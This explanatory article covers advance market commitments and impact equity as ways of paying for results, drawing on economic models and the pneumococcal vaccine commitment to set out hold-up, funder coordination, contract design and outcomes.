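# Advance market commitments and impact equity as ways to fund the reduction of catastrophic risk

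## Paying for effort and paying for results

Advance market commitments and impact equity are two ways to pay for useful work after it is done. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a stated standard, at stated prices and up to a stated sum. Impact equity is a proposed arrangement in which a charity would sell donors a stake in its past and future impact, much as a company sells stock. Early donors would hope to resell their stakes to later funders who can see how the work turned out.

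Economists first proposed advance market commitments (AMCs) for vaccines against diseases of poor countries. The people now promoting impact equity work mostly in AI safety. Both groups see a funding opportunity in the fortunes that the AI boom is creating. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, expects these fortunes to add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to philanthropy over the next few years. Some of that money may go to reducing catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code (2022) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserves the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would end in human extinction. Its examples of global catastrophic risks include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies.

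### Why prevention goes short of money

Economists call safety from a global catastrophe a public good because it reaches people whether or not they paid for it. If a measure costs $10 billion and spares each of fifty countries an expected loss of $1 billion, it is worth five times its price, but no country gains enough to buy it alone, and each has a reason to hope that the others will. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, writes this gap as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort put into prevention, MSB is the marginal benefit to society, and MPB is the marginal benefit to whoever makes the effort. Leigh adds that the same gap skews invention, because a firm that builds a more powerful technology keeps much of the profit, while most of the benefit of a safeguard goes to the builder's rivals and to strangers.

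Future people would lose the most from extinction, and they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them. Ethicists disagree about how much this matters. On the total view, which counts all the wellbeing there will ever be, extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only for people who exist, so failing to create future people does not wrong them.

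The case for spending more on prevention does not depend on how much weight we give future generations. Leigh cites a model of AI risk by the economist Charles Jones in which some calibrations that give them no weight justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on prevention, and the baseline "selfish" calibration justifies more than 8 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumed probability of disaster and the money value put on a small reduction in the risk of death, but they suggest that the free-rider problem among living people is enough to leave prevention underfunded.

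Even a product with paying customers can earn its maker far less than it is worth to the world. CGD gives an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid $6 to $40. Part of the difference is the benefit to people who never take the vaccine. Imitation also contributes where an invention is easy to copy, as does pressure on the price from governments that buy in bulk and from a public that will not tolerate high prices in an emergency. A company can foresee these limits on its revenue when deciding whether to prepare for the next pandemic.

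### Push funding and pull funding

A funder who wants to close the gap can pay for effort or for results. Push funding pays for effort before anyone knows the result, usually through a research grant. With pull funding, the funder promises money for a result and pays only when someone delivers it. To give a grant, a funder has to identify in advance a person or team able to do the work. Pull funding doesn't require that knowledge, but the funder has to define a good result precisely enough that both sides can later agree whether it has been delivered.

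Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, turn this into a procedure for governments. They ask whether the funder can state the problem, whether it can specify a solution that someone could verify, and whether it can identify capable performers beforehand. The answers narrow the choice:

- A funder that can specify the solution but cannot tell who is capable should look first at prizes, milestone payments, subsidies per unit and AMCs, and let the teams select themselves.
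- A funder that knows the problem and the good teams, but could not describe a solution, does better with research contracts, joint ventures or a programme whose managers steer the work as it develops.
- A funder that can do all three has the whole menu open to it, with ordinary procurement contracts, loans and project grants as the natural starting points.
- A funder that cannot even state the problem has to back the field as a whole, through training and tax credits, or else back researchers it trusts and let them choose.

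Clancy and colleagues treat the answers as matters of degree, and leave future work to test whether funders who follow the scheme get better results. They give AI safety as an example of a known problem without a specifiable solution. A policymaker may be sure that AI systems pose risks but be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would be. Their scheme therefore rules out an AMC for "safe AI", though perhaps not for some narrower product.

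American biofuel policy shows what can go wrong when the type of funding does not suit the technology. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into what they sold, effectively guaranteeing demand. Producers of corn ethanol had a mature process and met their volumes through 2022. Producers of cellulosic ethanol, which comes from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed advances in science and engineering, and they fell so far short that the regulator repeatedly cut the required volumes. The law was a mandate, not an AMC, but its results suggest that an AMC would also be better at getting factories built than at producing discoveries.

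When the work fails, the funder bears the loss under push funding and the performer bears it under pull funding. CGD emphasizes that a pull funder pays nothing if nobody succeeds, but this protection has a price, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a firm must spend $10 million today on work for which a funder will pay in eight years. If the firm's investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, it needs about $21 million at the end to break even. If the work also has only a one-in-four chance of success, the promised reward must be about $86 million. The funder's expected payment is still about $21 million, since it has a three-in-four chance of paying nothing. If a government that borrows at 4 per cent had instead paid the $10 million as a grant, the grant would have cost it under $14 million by the end of the eight years.

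The extra payment gives teams a stronger incentive to succeed and deters those that know their chances are poor. Whether it is worth paying depends partly on which teams drop out. Clancy and colleagues warn that capable teams without patient investors may never enter, in which case a pull mechanism can lower the overall chance of success even if each remaining team works harder. Paying in stages reduces this problem. After a supply contract with Kistler Aerospace fell through, NASA offered fixed payments for completed milestones in developing a private cargo spacecraft, and newcomers such as SpaceX were able to take part.

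Few economists who favour pull funding want it to replace grants. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes it as a supplement to direct support for research. A grant can pay for early exploration that no firm would risk for a prize, and a prize or an AMC can then give firms a reason to turn the finding into a finished product.

### Four instruments side by side

The table compares an ordinary grant with three instruments that tie money to results. An inducement prize is a fixed award, announced beforehand, for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 km twice in two weeks. A retroactive funder, in the last column, pays for work after judging what it achieved.

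| | Grant | Inducement prize | AMC | Impact equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | The funder approves a proposal | A contestant is first or best to meet the goal | A supplier sells units that meet the standard | A donor buys shares; later, a retroactive funder buys them from the donor |
| Who fixes the value | The funder, before the work | The funder, before the work, as a lump sum | The funder, before the work, as a sum per unit with an overall limit | Share buyers at each round, and finally the retroactive funder, after the work |
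| When the money moves | Before or during the work | After the judges confirm success | As units sell, often over years | To the charity at each round; to early donors only on resale |
| Who carries the loss if the work fails | The funder | The contestants | The supplier | The donors who hold the shares |

The prize and the AMC look alike on most rows, but a prize winner can collect the money and stop after the technical success, while a supplier under an AMC earns the subsidy only on units that somebody takes. Where buyers contribute some of their own money, their willingness to pay tests whether the product is useful. Kremer and colleagues value that test most for distant inventions, where a product could meet the written specification and still be unwanted.

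Impact equity combines early funding with an incentive to produce results. The charity gets cash early, as with a grant, but the investor's judgement of who is able replaces that of a grant committee. The incentive comes from the hope of reselling the equity, at a price that no one has fixed. Nobody has to define success beforehand, which is the main attraction of impact equity for fields where nobody can.

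The approaches in the four columns are not backed by equal amounts of experience. AMCs have a record of large contracts. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to the first, for pneumococcal vaccine, and Frontier, a group led by the payments company Stripe, has commitments of $1.8 billion to buy carbon removal. Even so, a CGD post counts only a handful of AMCs in the seventeen years since the vaccine scheme began. Its writer directs a group that designs such schemes and is looking for funders, so the post's admission that they remain rare deserves more weight than its praise for them.

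Impact equity has no record of large contracts. *What happened to impact markets*, written from inside Manifund, a charity that set out to build markets in impact, reports that the plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out". It describes demonstrations in "fake dollars" as the next step. The paper still supports the idea, calling such markets the best system known for coordinating philanthropy at scale.

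### Hold-up, or why the promise must bind

Pull funding changes what people do today only if they believe they will get the money later. The standard reason to doubt this is hold-up, in which a buyer uses its bargaining power to force the price down after the supplier has made an investment it can't recover.

A vaccine plant might cost $60 million to build and make 20 million doses, at a further $1 a dose for materials and labour. If the buyer, a health ministry, values each dose at $5, the doses are worth $100 million and cost $80 million, so the plant is worth building. But the two sides settle the price after the plant is built, when the firm can no longer recover the $60 million. Any price above $1 is then better for the firm than leaving the plant idle. If the two sides split the difference between $1 and $5, the price is $3. The firm earns $40 million above its running costs but loses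 $20 million on the project, so a firm that expects this outcome will not build the plant.

If the ministry instead signs a contract at $4.50 before construction starts, the firm makes $10 million and the ministry gets $100 million worth of vaccine for $90 million. Both are better off than with no plant, although the technology is the same. Kremer and colleagues give this rationale for AMCs, and the formal model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* has the same structure: a donor negotiates on behalf of a poor country with a supplier that has already invested. The firm in the example only chooses whether to build, but in practice a firm may also build too small a plant, which is often the more serious danger for a vaccine close to approval.

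A signed contract does not always hold a funder to its promise. A funder that promises to reward "work to improve pandemic preparedness" can always claim afterwards that the work fell short, and a court would struggle to disagree. A promise to pay for a vaccine with a stated effectiveness against stated families of virus is much harder to evade. Clancy and colleagues give this as the main reason why paying for results requires tighter contracts than paying for effort. They also note that American budget rules generally stop agencies from paying out money after the period for which Congress granted it, so an AMC that might pay in ten years may need someone outside the agency to hold the fund. In the pneumococcal scheme, the World Bank held the donors' money in trust.

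Impact equity seems to expose investors to a greater risk of underpayment than an AMC does. The retroactive funder does not have to define success in advance, which is part of the appeal, but this leaves investors with nothing to enforce. Someone who puts $100,000 into a young charity hoping to receive $300,000 may be offered only $20,000. The investor's only protection is that the funder may want to keep its reputation with future investors, or that a rival funder may offer more.

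### Funder chicken

Hold-up occurs between a buyer and a supplier, but funders can also reach a standoff with one another. In funder chicken, each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay for a project they all want funded. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a 2014 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates the problem with two donors, Alice and Bob. Each is willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap, so each has reason to conceal their plans and wait.

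In this example, the funding gap is $100,000. Alice and Bob each have $100,000, value the finished project at $150,000, and have a second-choice cause that is worth to them exactly what they spend on it. If Alice fills the gap alone, she gets $150,000 of value, while Bob gets $250,000 because he benefits from the same project and keeps his money for his second choice. If they split the bill, each gets $200,000. If neither pays, each gets $100,000. Alice would therefore rather pay than let the project fail, but she would much rather Bob paid, and Bob is in the same position. Both wait, and the charity spends the year raising money.

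The example assumes that Alice puts no value on whatever Bob does with the money he saves. A commenter under the GiveWell post pointed out that donors who trusted each other's judgement would hardly mind which of them paid, since the spare money would go somewhere good either way. Funder chicken arises only when donors disagree somewhat about the second-best use of the money, as real donors usually do.

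GiveWell faced this problem that year when a donor disclosed a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use about $6.3 million in total, and the donor thought it could use more. If GiveWell had counted the donor's $1 million towards its own target, SCI would have raised $6.3 million with or without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between, to avoid penalizing future donors for disclosing their plans.

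Donors can also delay out of fear, without any such calculation. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* describes foundations that refuse to be the first to back a project but may join in once someone else has formally committed. Because these funders are waiting for reassurance, one visible early commitment might bring in the rest, whereas in Alice and Bob's case it would send the other donor away.

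*When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), another Manifund piece, contrasts this with venture capital, where investors race to back a promising company because the early ones get the best price. Impact equity is meant to give donors the same reason to hurry. In the example, if Alice pays the whole $100,000 in return for shares and later sells them to Bob for $60,000, she finishes with $210,000 and Bob with $190,000. She no longer has a reason to wait for him. But by the time she offers him the shares, the project already exists, so Bob can keep his $60,000 and lose nothing, unless he wants Alice to go first again next year.

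## How an advance market commitment is designed

### From a purchase fund to a contract

Around 2000, malaria, tuberculosis and the strains of HIV common in Africa were killing about 5 million people a year, yet companies did little research on vaccines against them. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (2000), the economist Michael Kremer blamed this largely on developers' fear that they could not sell enough vaccine at a high enough price to recover their research costs. He wanted donors to promise to buy the vaccines if anyone developed them. Governments might do well to direct basic research themselves, but Kremer saw an advantage in this kind of pull funding for the later, more applied stages.

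In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II*, Kremer (2000) suggested that donors pledge about $250 million a year for ten years for each vaccine, which he estimated would save a year of life for about $10. In the book version of *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, Kremer (2001) mentioned that donors worried about paying for three vaccines at once could cap the total, for example at $520 million a year.

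Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster developed the theory at greater length in their book *Strong Medicine* (2004). In their version, donors top up the price of a new vaccine, and a firm that accepts the top-up agrees to sell at close to the cost of production. Firms need the prospect of high prices to invest in research, while poor countries need low prices. Barder, Kremer and Williams (2023) describe the AMC as a way to separate the two.

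In 2003 the Center for Global Development (CGD) convened a working group of economists, lawyers, public health specialists and people from industry to find out whether sponsors could turn this idea into an enforceable contract. The result was *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005), which includes model term sheets for a Framework Agreement and a Guarantee and Supply Agreement. Two months after its publication, the G7 finance ministers agreed that such commitments were potentially a powerful incentive, according to CGD's *Advance Market Commitment* page.

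A Center for Global Development consultation draft lists the health policy scholar Donald Light as a member of the group, but the final report does not. In *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, Light (2005) later warned government and foundation leaders that the report gave them poor advice. Later academic papers cite his article for the objection that AMCs cost too much.

### The terms

In the working group's sample offer, the maker of a new vaccine receives $15 per treatment for the first 200 million treatments. The country that uses the vaccine pays $1 of this, and the sponsors add a $14 top-up. The market is therefore worth $3 billion, of which the sponsors pay at most $2.8 billion. *Advance Market Commitments for Vaccines Working Paper and Spread Sheet* (Levine, Berndt and colleagues) likewise sets the price per person immunised, so a firm gains nothing by making a vaccine that takes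 more doses to work.

The working group wanted the contract to specify what a product must achieve and leave the method to the firm. A malaria contract, for example, might require protection against a set share of severe cases for a set number of years. An independent committee then decides whether a product qualifies. If the donors decided, they could also use the threat of rejection to hold up the firm, demanding a lower price after it had paid for development.

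The **tail price** is the low, fixed price at which the maker has to keep selling after the subsidy runs out. It is needed because donors rarely agree to subsidise a product for ever, and a country may hesitate to adopt a vaccine that it might not be able to afford later. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* gives a further reason for a price cap. Without one, a firm can gain by keeping its factory small, because scarce doses fetch more in bargaining. The contract also has to oblige the firm to deliver a certain amount, since a firm bound only by a cap can refuse to supply until the donor agrees to lift it.

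Under the **demand condition**, sponsors pay only when a country orders the vaccine and contributes its own share. The country's contribution guards against sham sales of a useless vaccine that meets the specification. In the formal model, the donor cannot use the money in the fund for anything else, so the donor and the firm both gain by going through with such a sale and dividing the proceeds. A country that must pay even a small copayment has no such reason to go along. The copayment, called a "kill switch" in the model, also protects sponsors if the need disappears. If genetic modification wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, for example, countries would stop ordering the vaccine and the payments would stop.

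This protection leaves the supplier with the risk that countries order late or not at all. A sponsor could instead give the firm a right to sell a set quantity at the subsidy rate, but in the model this can lead a firm with weak bargaining power to build less capacity than it would with no AMC. The donor knows that if talks over a higher price break down, the firm will keep selling for the subsidy alone, so the donor has little reason to offer more. The guarantee works well in the model when the subsidy covers the full cost of a dose and never runs out, but this requires a much larger promise from the sponsor.

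*Strong Medicine* concentrated the reward on a single supplier and relied on the price cap to keep the vaccine affordable. The working group preferred to let later entrants share the fund, but not "me too" copies, and the pneumococcal scheme held back money for firms that might arrive later. Competition protects buyers from shortages and, once the contract ends, from price rises. But money held for later entrants reduces the reward for being first, so where no vaccine exists yet, a plan to support several can cost much more in total. Attracting a single supplier costs less, but the approach depends on someone enforcing price caps and penalties for interrupted supply over many years, which Kremer and colleagues concede may be difficult.

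In 2000 Kremer argued that, given suitable legal language, a commitment's credibility depends more on its rules for eligibility and price than on whether donors put the cash in a separate account. The working group's lawyers found no need for a new kind of law, and Barder (2005), in a brief also titled *Making Markets for Vaccines*, reports the group's conclusion that a contract could rest on generally accepted legal practice.

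The formal model shows why the account can still matter. If the donors can take back whatever the scheme doesn't spend, each dollar of top-up costs them a dollar, just as it would without the scheme. They will then bargain just as hard over the price, and the firm's incentive will not change. The promise changes that incentive only if the donors cannot divert the money, for instance because the firm could sue them if they tried. Kremer's earlier point therefore holds only if a legal claim covers the use of the fund as well as the definition of the product.

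### Distant and close targets

The right terms depend on how far the product is from the market. When the target is distant, as a malaria vaccine was in 2005, firms still have to do the research. When it is close, candidates are already in late trials, and firms mainly have to decide how much production capacity to build for poor countries. *Strong Medicine* focused on distant targets, but the sponsors of the first AMC chose a close one, perhaps to get a quicker result.

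What a firm knows that the funder doesn't also depends on how far the vaccine is from completion. Kremer and colleagues note that early in development, the researchers working on a vaccine know more than the funder about its chance of success. Published trials later give the funder that information, but by then the firm has settled on a production process and knows its costs better than the funder does.

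Politics tends to favour close targets. A firm with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby, and may press for a specification that excludes its rivals. A politician who backs a distant target may have left office before it produces results. Kremer and colleagues think distant targets might do more good overall, and suggest launching commitments for some close and some distant targets together.

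In the model, research is a yes-or-no decision, so what counts is the total reward. Let R be the cost of research and V the profit, before research costs, that the firm could expect from the vaccine with no AMC. F is the size of the fund, and b, a number between 0 and 1, is the firm's share of whatever it and the donor bargain over. The firm goes ahead if

V + bF ≥ R,

so the smallest fund that works is

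F = (R − V) / b.

The formula divides by b because, in the model, a sale requires both sides to agree, so the donor can claim part of the fund's value in exchange for agreeing. If research costs $500 million, the firm expects a profit of $100 million without help, and it keeps half of what it bargains over, so b is 0.5, the fund must hold $800 million. If a contract fixes the payment beforehand and leaves nothing to negotiate, b rises towards 1 and the required fund falls towards $400 million.

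### Illustrative example: the smallest fund that makes a firm invest

In the model, research is certain to succeed. The following example uses invented numbers and adds a chance of failure. All sums are in today's money.

- Developing the vaccine costs $200 million, and the chance of success is one in five.
- Each dose costs $3 to make, including its share of the cost of the factory.
- Poor countries will order 200 million doses at a copayment of $1 each.
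- The contract fixes the top-up, so the firm keeps all of it. The tail price just covers the firm's costs, so later sales bring no profit.

Since the firm expects to succeed once in five attempts, a success must earn it $200 million ÷ 0.2 = $1 billion above its production costs. Making the doses costs another $600 million, so the firm needs revenue of $1.6 billion. The countries pay $200 million, so the fund must supply the remaining $1.4 billion, a top-up of $7 a dose.

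Suppose the firm believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the sponsor will not pay. If the fund stays at $1.4 billion, the firm has only a 14 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.7) of making its $1 billion. That chance is worth $140 million but costs $200 million, so the firm stays out.

To bring the firm back, the sponsor must raise the profit on a success to $200 million ÷ 0.14, or about $1.43 billion. The fund grows to $1.83 billion and the top-up to $9.14 a dose. This assumes the firm learns of a refusal before it builds the factory. If it learns only after making all the doses and selling them for the copayment, the fund must be $2 billion.

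Doubt about whether a sponsor will pay raises its costs, even if it always intended to pay. In the milder case, its expected payment still rises from $280 million to about $366 million, allowing for the four-in-five chance of failure. The extra $86 million buys no additional vaccine and doesn't make success more likely, so the sponsor could reasonably spend a good deal on lawyers and an escrow account to remove the doubt.

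### Why a subsidy per dose may add no capacity

For a close target the research is largely done, and the firm decides how much to build. Let c be the cost of making a dose, k the yearly cost of the capacity to make one dose a year, and D(p) the number of doses a year that the donor would want at a price of p. If the donor owned the factory, it would choose a capacity of D(c + k). A separate firm pays the whole of k but keeps only the share b of the gains when it later bargains with the donor, so it builds only

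D(c + k/b).

A firm with half the bargaining power therefore acts as if capacity cost twice as much as it does, and a firm with no bargaining power builds no capacity.

In another invented example, a dose costs $1 to make and the capacity for it costs $3 a year, b is one half, and the donor would want 200 million doses a year if they were free and 20 million fewer for each dollar added to the price. The efficient capacity is 120 million doses a year, but without an AMC the firm builds 60 million.

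A subsidy on each dose gives a firm no reason to build a larger plant if the subsidy comes from a fixed fund and the money still in the fund earns interest at the same rate as the firm's own money. Suppose the fund holds $600 million and pays $2 a dose. Ignoring interest, a plant that makes 60 million doses a year empties the fund in five years, and a plant twice as large empties it in two and a half. The firm collects the whole fund in both cases, and the interest compensates it for waiting longer with the smaller plant. In the notation used above, its profit from a capacity of Q is V(Q) + bF. The second term is the same whatever Q is, so the donor spends $600 million and the firm builds the same plant it would have built without the subsidy.

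This exact result depends on who receives the interest. If a third party receives it, such as the bank that holds the fund, the firm has some reason to hurry, and so to build more. The result also holds with several suppliers, as long as they would use all their capacity without the scheme.

One remedy is a supply commitment, in which the donor sets a target and a firm that commits to supply a tenth of it can draw a tenth of the fund. A firm can therefore draw more money by committing more capacity. A stricter contract, which economists call a forcing contract, pays only if the firm produces the full amount specified. The table shows both contracts applied to the example, with the terms that suit the donor best. It gives the cost of the fund as a yearly sum, in addition to the price that the two sides agree for the doses.

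| Design | Capacity, million doses a year | Cost of the fund, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AMC | 60 | 0 |
| Subsidy per dose from a limited fund | 60 | Any amount |
| Supply commitment | 80 | 80 |
| Forcing contract | 120 | 90 |

The supply commitment stops short of 120 million because the donor has to raise the rate on every dose to obtain one more. A forcing contract avoids this. It only has to leave the firm no worse off than if it had refused, which makes the smallest fund

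F = [V(60) − V(120)] / b.

In the example, without an AMC the firm would make $45 million a year from the small plant and nothing from the large one, so the fund must be worth $90 million a year.

Donors could also pay a firm to build a factory, but the firm might then sell the building or build a poor one, so paying for output is safer. Development finance institutions and philanthropies have still begun to try instruments that reward capacity. *Increasing the Supply of Health Products in Underserved Regions* (Kazaz, Webster and Yadav, 2023) compares subsidies of this kind with a subsidy on sales.

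The economists who advised on the pneumococcal scheme recommended replacing the original plan's plain subsidy with a supply commitment. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* supports that choice, but all three of its authors had sat on the advisory group, so its model is better read as a formal version of their reasoning than as an independent check on it. A plain subsidy is useful for a vaccine that is still far from being developed because it rewards the firm for having a vaccine to sell, though it gives the firm no reason to build more production capacity.

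### Setting the size without knowing the costs

A real sponsor does not know the numbers in these examples. The advisers to the pneumococcal scheme interviewed people in the industry, hired consultants and used their own experts, and still struggled to narrow the range of plausible costs per dose.

One way to set the size of a commitment is to look at what attracts investment elsewhere. *Advanced Markets for a Malaria Vaccine* (Berndt, Glennerster and colleagues, 2005) describes the aim as a binding offer that lets a developer recover its large initial spending. The Center for Global Development's figure of $3 billion per disease is about the revenue a typical medicine earns in rich countries. Its working group estimated that a malaria vaccine bought on these terms would cost less than $15 per year of life saved, so sponsors could pay well above what firms needed and still get good value.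 But $3 billion may be more than necessary, because typical medicines in rich countries may earn far more than it takes to get them developed. The working group recommended checking the benchmark against other revenue data.

Kremer had earlier suggested starting with a modest price and raising it if it did not prompt research. This could save a lot of money if costs turned out to be low. But a firm that expects the price to rise has a reason to delay, and children would then wait longer for the vaccine.

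For a close target, the sponsor can offer a menu of contracts and infer the firm's costs from the one it chooses. But a low-cost firm may claim to have high costs to get more generous terms. In the capacity example, suppose a dose is equally likely to cost $1 or $2 to make, and only the firm knows which. If the sponsor knew the cost was $2, it would order 100 million doses a year. The best menu offers only 90 million to a firm that claims a cost of $2, so that a $1 firm has less to gain by lying. The sponsor therefore gets less vaccine if the cost is $2, and it still leaves a $1 firm with extra profit, which critics who later learn the true cost can attack as a giveaway. A distant target may avoid this problem, because the firm does not yet know its production costs either. This sometimes makes a distant target cheaper for the donor, even though the fund also has to pay for research.

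Where the sponsor has to name a single price, Kremer and colleagues argue that it should err on the high side. A price that is too high wastes money that could have bought health in other ways. A price that is too low may mean that no firm supplies the vaccine. They compare the $3.50 a dose offered in the pneumococcal scheme with a hypothetical $2, and ask how large a risk of refusal the donor should run to save $1.50. The lower price is worth trying only if the chance of refusal is below

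(health that $1.50 buys elsewhere) ÷ (health from one dose − health that $3.55 buys elsewhere),

where $3.55 is the donor's full cost per dose at the lower price, including the subsidy and delivery but net of the copayment. They put the benefit of a dose at 0.063 years of healthy life. If the donor's next-best use of money costs $1,638 per year of healthy life, the lower price is a mistake once the chance of refusal exceeds 1.5 per cent. If the alternative costs $500, the limit is 5.4 per cent, and if it costs $150, about 25 per cent. The case for generosity therefore weakens quickly for a donor who has other excellent things to fund. On the other hand, the calculation treats supply as all or nothing. If a higher price also leads firms to build more, the case for paying it gets stronger.

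The same reasoning favours low copayments. Even against the $150 alternative, cutting the copayment from 20 cents to zero would be worthwhile if it raised the number of doses used by about 5 per cent. But eliminating the copayment also removes the kill switch, so it makes more sense for a close product, whose quality the sponsors can already judge, than for one that hasn't been invented yet.

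## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Five governments and the Gates Foundation made it the target of the first AMC. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in lower-income countries, ran the scheme, and UNICEF bought the vaccines. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* lists pledges of $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the United Kingdom, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation. The parties signed the legal agreements in June 2009.

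The donors chose a vaccine that was close to market. Kremer and colleagues note that a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and that vaccines also covering the strains of poorer countries were in late-stage trials. GSK launched its version in Europe in 2009, before any firm had signed a supply contract under the AMC. The case is therefore only weak evidence about whether an AMC can get new products invented, though it is a fair test of whether one can get factories built and doses into poor countries.

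### What each side promised

The target was 200 million doses a year. According to Gavi's *How it works*, a firm that joined had to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at a tail price of no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it could draw a share of the fund equal to its share of the target:

share of fund = (doses promised per year ÷ 200 million) × $1.5 billion.

A firm that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, would earn $375 million, paid as a top-up of $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses. With the top-up, the firm received $7 for each of those doses. The scheme's economic advisers had recommended this supply commitment.

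The $1.5 billion covered only the top-up. Gavi paid the tail price from its general budget, with each country contributing a copayment, which Kremer and colleagues put at 20 cents a dose. Of the $448 million that Gavi sent UNICEF for the vaccine in 2019, only $74 million came from the AMC. If firms had supplied the whole target for ten years at $3.50 a dose, tail-price payments would have totaled $7 billion.

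To be eligible, a vaccine had to match a written profile covering such things as the strains it protected against and its packaging. An independent committee decided whether it did. The offer was open to 73 countries, provided they already vaccinated 70 per cent of children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

Firms kept most of the risk that countries would order late. The standard contract required the buyer to take only 20 per cent of the promised supply in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. Firms were much better protected against default by a donor, because the World Bank, which held the donors' money, committed to pay the top-up on schedule even if a donor did not.

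That protection was expensive. Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the French version of an independent final evaluation also published in English, reports that people involved thought the World Bank's services cost a lot for what they added, although a much smaller Gavi had probably needed them at the start. They also said the legal structure was very complex, which raised costs for everyone and made the scheme hard to adjust.

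### What one contract paid

In March 2010 GSK agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for up to ten years, starting in January 2012. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* gives the terms needed to calculate what the firm stood to earn.

Thirty million doses is 15 per cent of the target, so GSK could draw 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that pays the top-up on about 64 million doses, or 21 per cent of the 300 million in the contract. If GSK had sold all 300 million at the original tail price, it would have received $1.05 billion from Gavi and the countries, plus $225 million from the AMC. The total of $1.275 billion is $4.25 a dose.

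GSK cut its tail price to $3.05 from 2017. If it had sold half the doses by then, its total revenue would come to about $1.21 billion. Its profit also depends on production costs, which outsiders do not know. The timing helped GSK too, because the topped-up doses come first and bring in $450 million, about 35 per cent of the original total, while the firm is still paying for its factory.

UNICEF, buying on Gavi's behalf, signed eight such contracts with three firms.

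| Signed | Firm | Doses a year, millions | Tail price at signing | Share of the fund, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 | $3.50 | 225 |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 | $3.50 | 225 |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 | $3.50 | 135 |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 | $3.50 | 135 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 | $3.40 | 180 |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 | $3.40 | 195 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 | $2.95 | 142.5 |
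| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 | $2.00 | 75 |

Together the contracts cover 175 million doses a year and use $1.3125 billion of the fund, leaving $187.5 million unallocated. The top-up averages 75 cents a dose in every row. Serum Institute accepted a tail price of $2.00 and got the same 75 cents as GSK did at $3.50, so a firm could not win a larger subsidy per dose by charging less. The evaluators thought this and Serum's late arrival probably explained why the scheme did little to make firms compete on price.

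### Doses, shortages and prices

GSK's vaccine, which covers ten strains, qualified for the AMC on 16 April 2010, and Pfizer's, which covers thirteen, on 23 August. The first rollout under the scheme began in Nicaragua that December. UNICEF bought 7 million doses in 2010, 58 million in 2013 and 164 million in 2016, and purchases then stayed near that level until 2019. They fell 14 per cent to 139 million in 2020, according to a summary of the final annual report by Precision Vaccinations (2021). The pandemic may have contributed, but Gavi had already expected some countries to order less that year because they had stock to use up. Annual purchases never reached the target of 200 million doses.

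By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. Gavi counted 184 million immunised children by the end of 2018 and projected 225 million by the end of 2019. Coverage across the 73 countries rose from 1 per cent of children in 2010 to 48 per cent in 2018. Of the 57 countries that had introduced the vaccine by 2016, 52 were soon giving it to at least 90 per cent as many children as received the standard diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine.

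India is much of the reason that the vaccine reached only 48 per cent of children even though 60 countries had introduced it. An AMC can give firms a reason to build capacity, but governments still have to decide to use the vaccine, and India did not introduce it until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that if India had taken it up as it did an earlier vaccine against the bacterium Hib, the scheme would have immunised about 53 per cent more children by 2018.

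For the first three or four years, supply was the tighter limit. Countries had to postpone introductions or wait for the product they wanted. In 2012 both firms ran at full capacity, and UNICEF bought about 10 million doses early to prepare for the following year.

Later problems came from the forecasts, in which Gavi and UNICEF repeatedly predicted more demand, and sooner, than countries showed. Firms had to pay to store unsold vaccine and, the evaluators found, lost confidence in the forecasts. That is a serious fault in an AMC, which works by persuading firms that orders will come.

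Prices fell slowly. GSK cut its price per dose from $3.50 to $3.05 in 2017. Pfizer cut its price to $3.40 in 2013 and $3.30 in 2014, and then, for doses in a new four-dose vial, to $3.05 in 2017, $2.95 in 2018 and $2.90 in 2019. Gavi expects these cuts to save $546 million over the life of the contracts.

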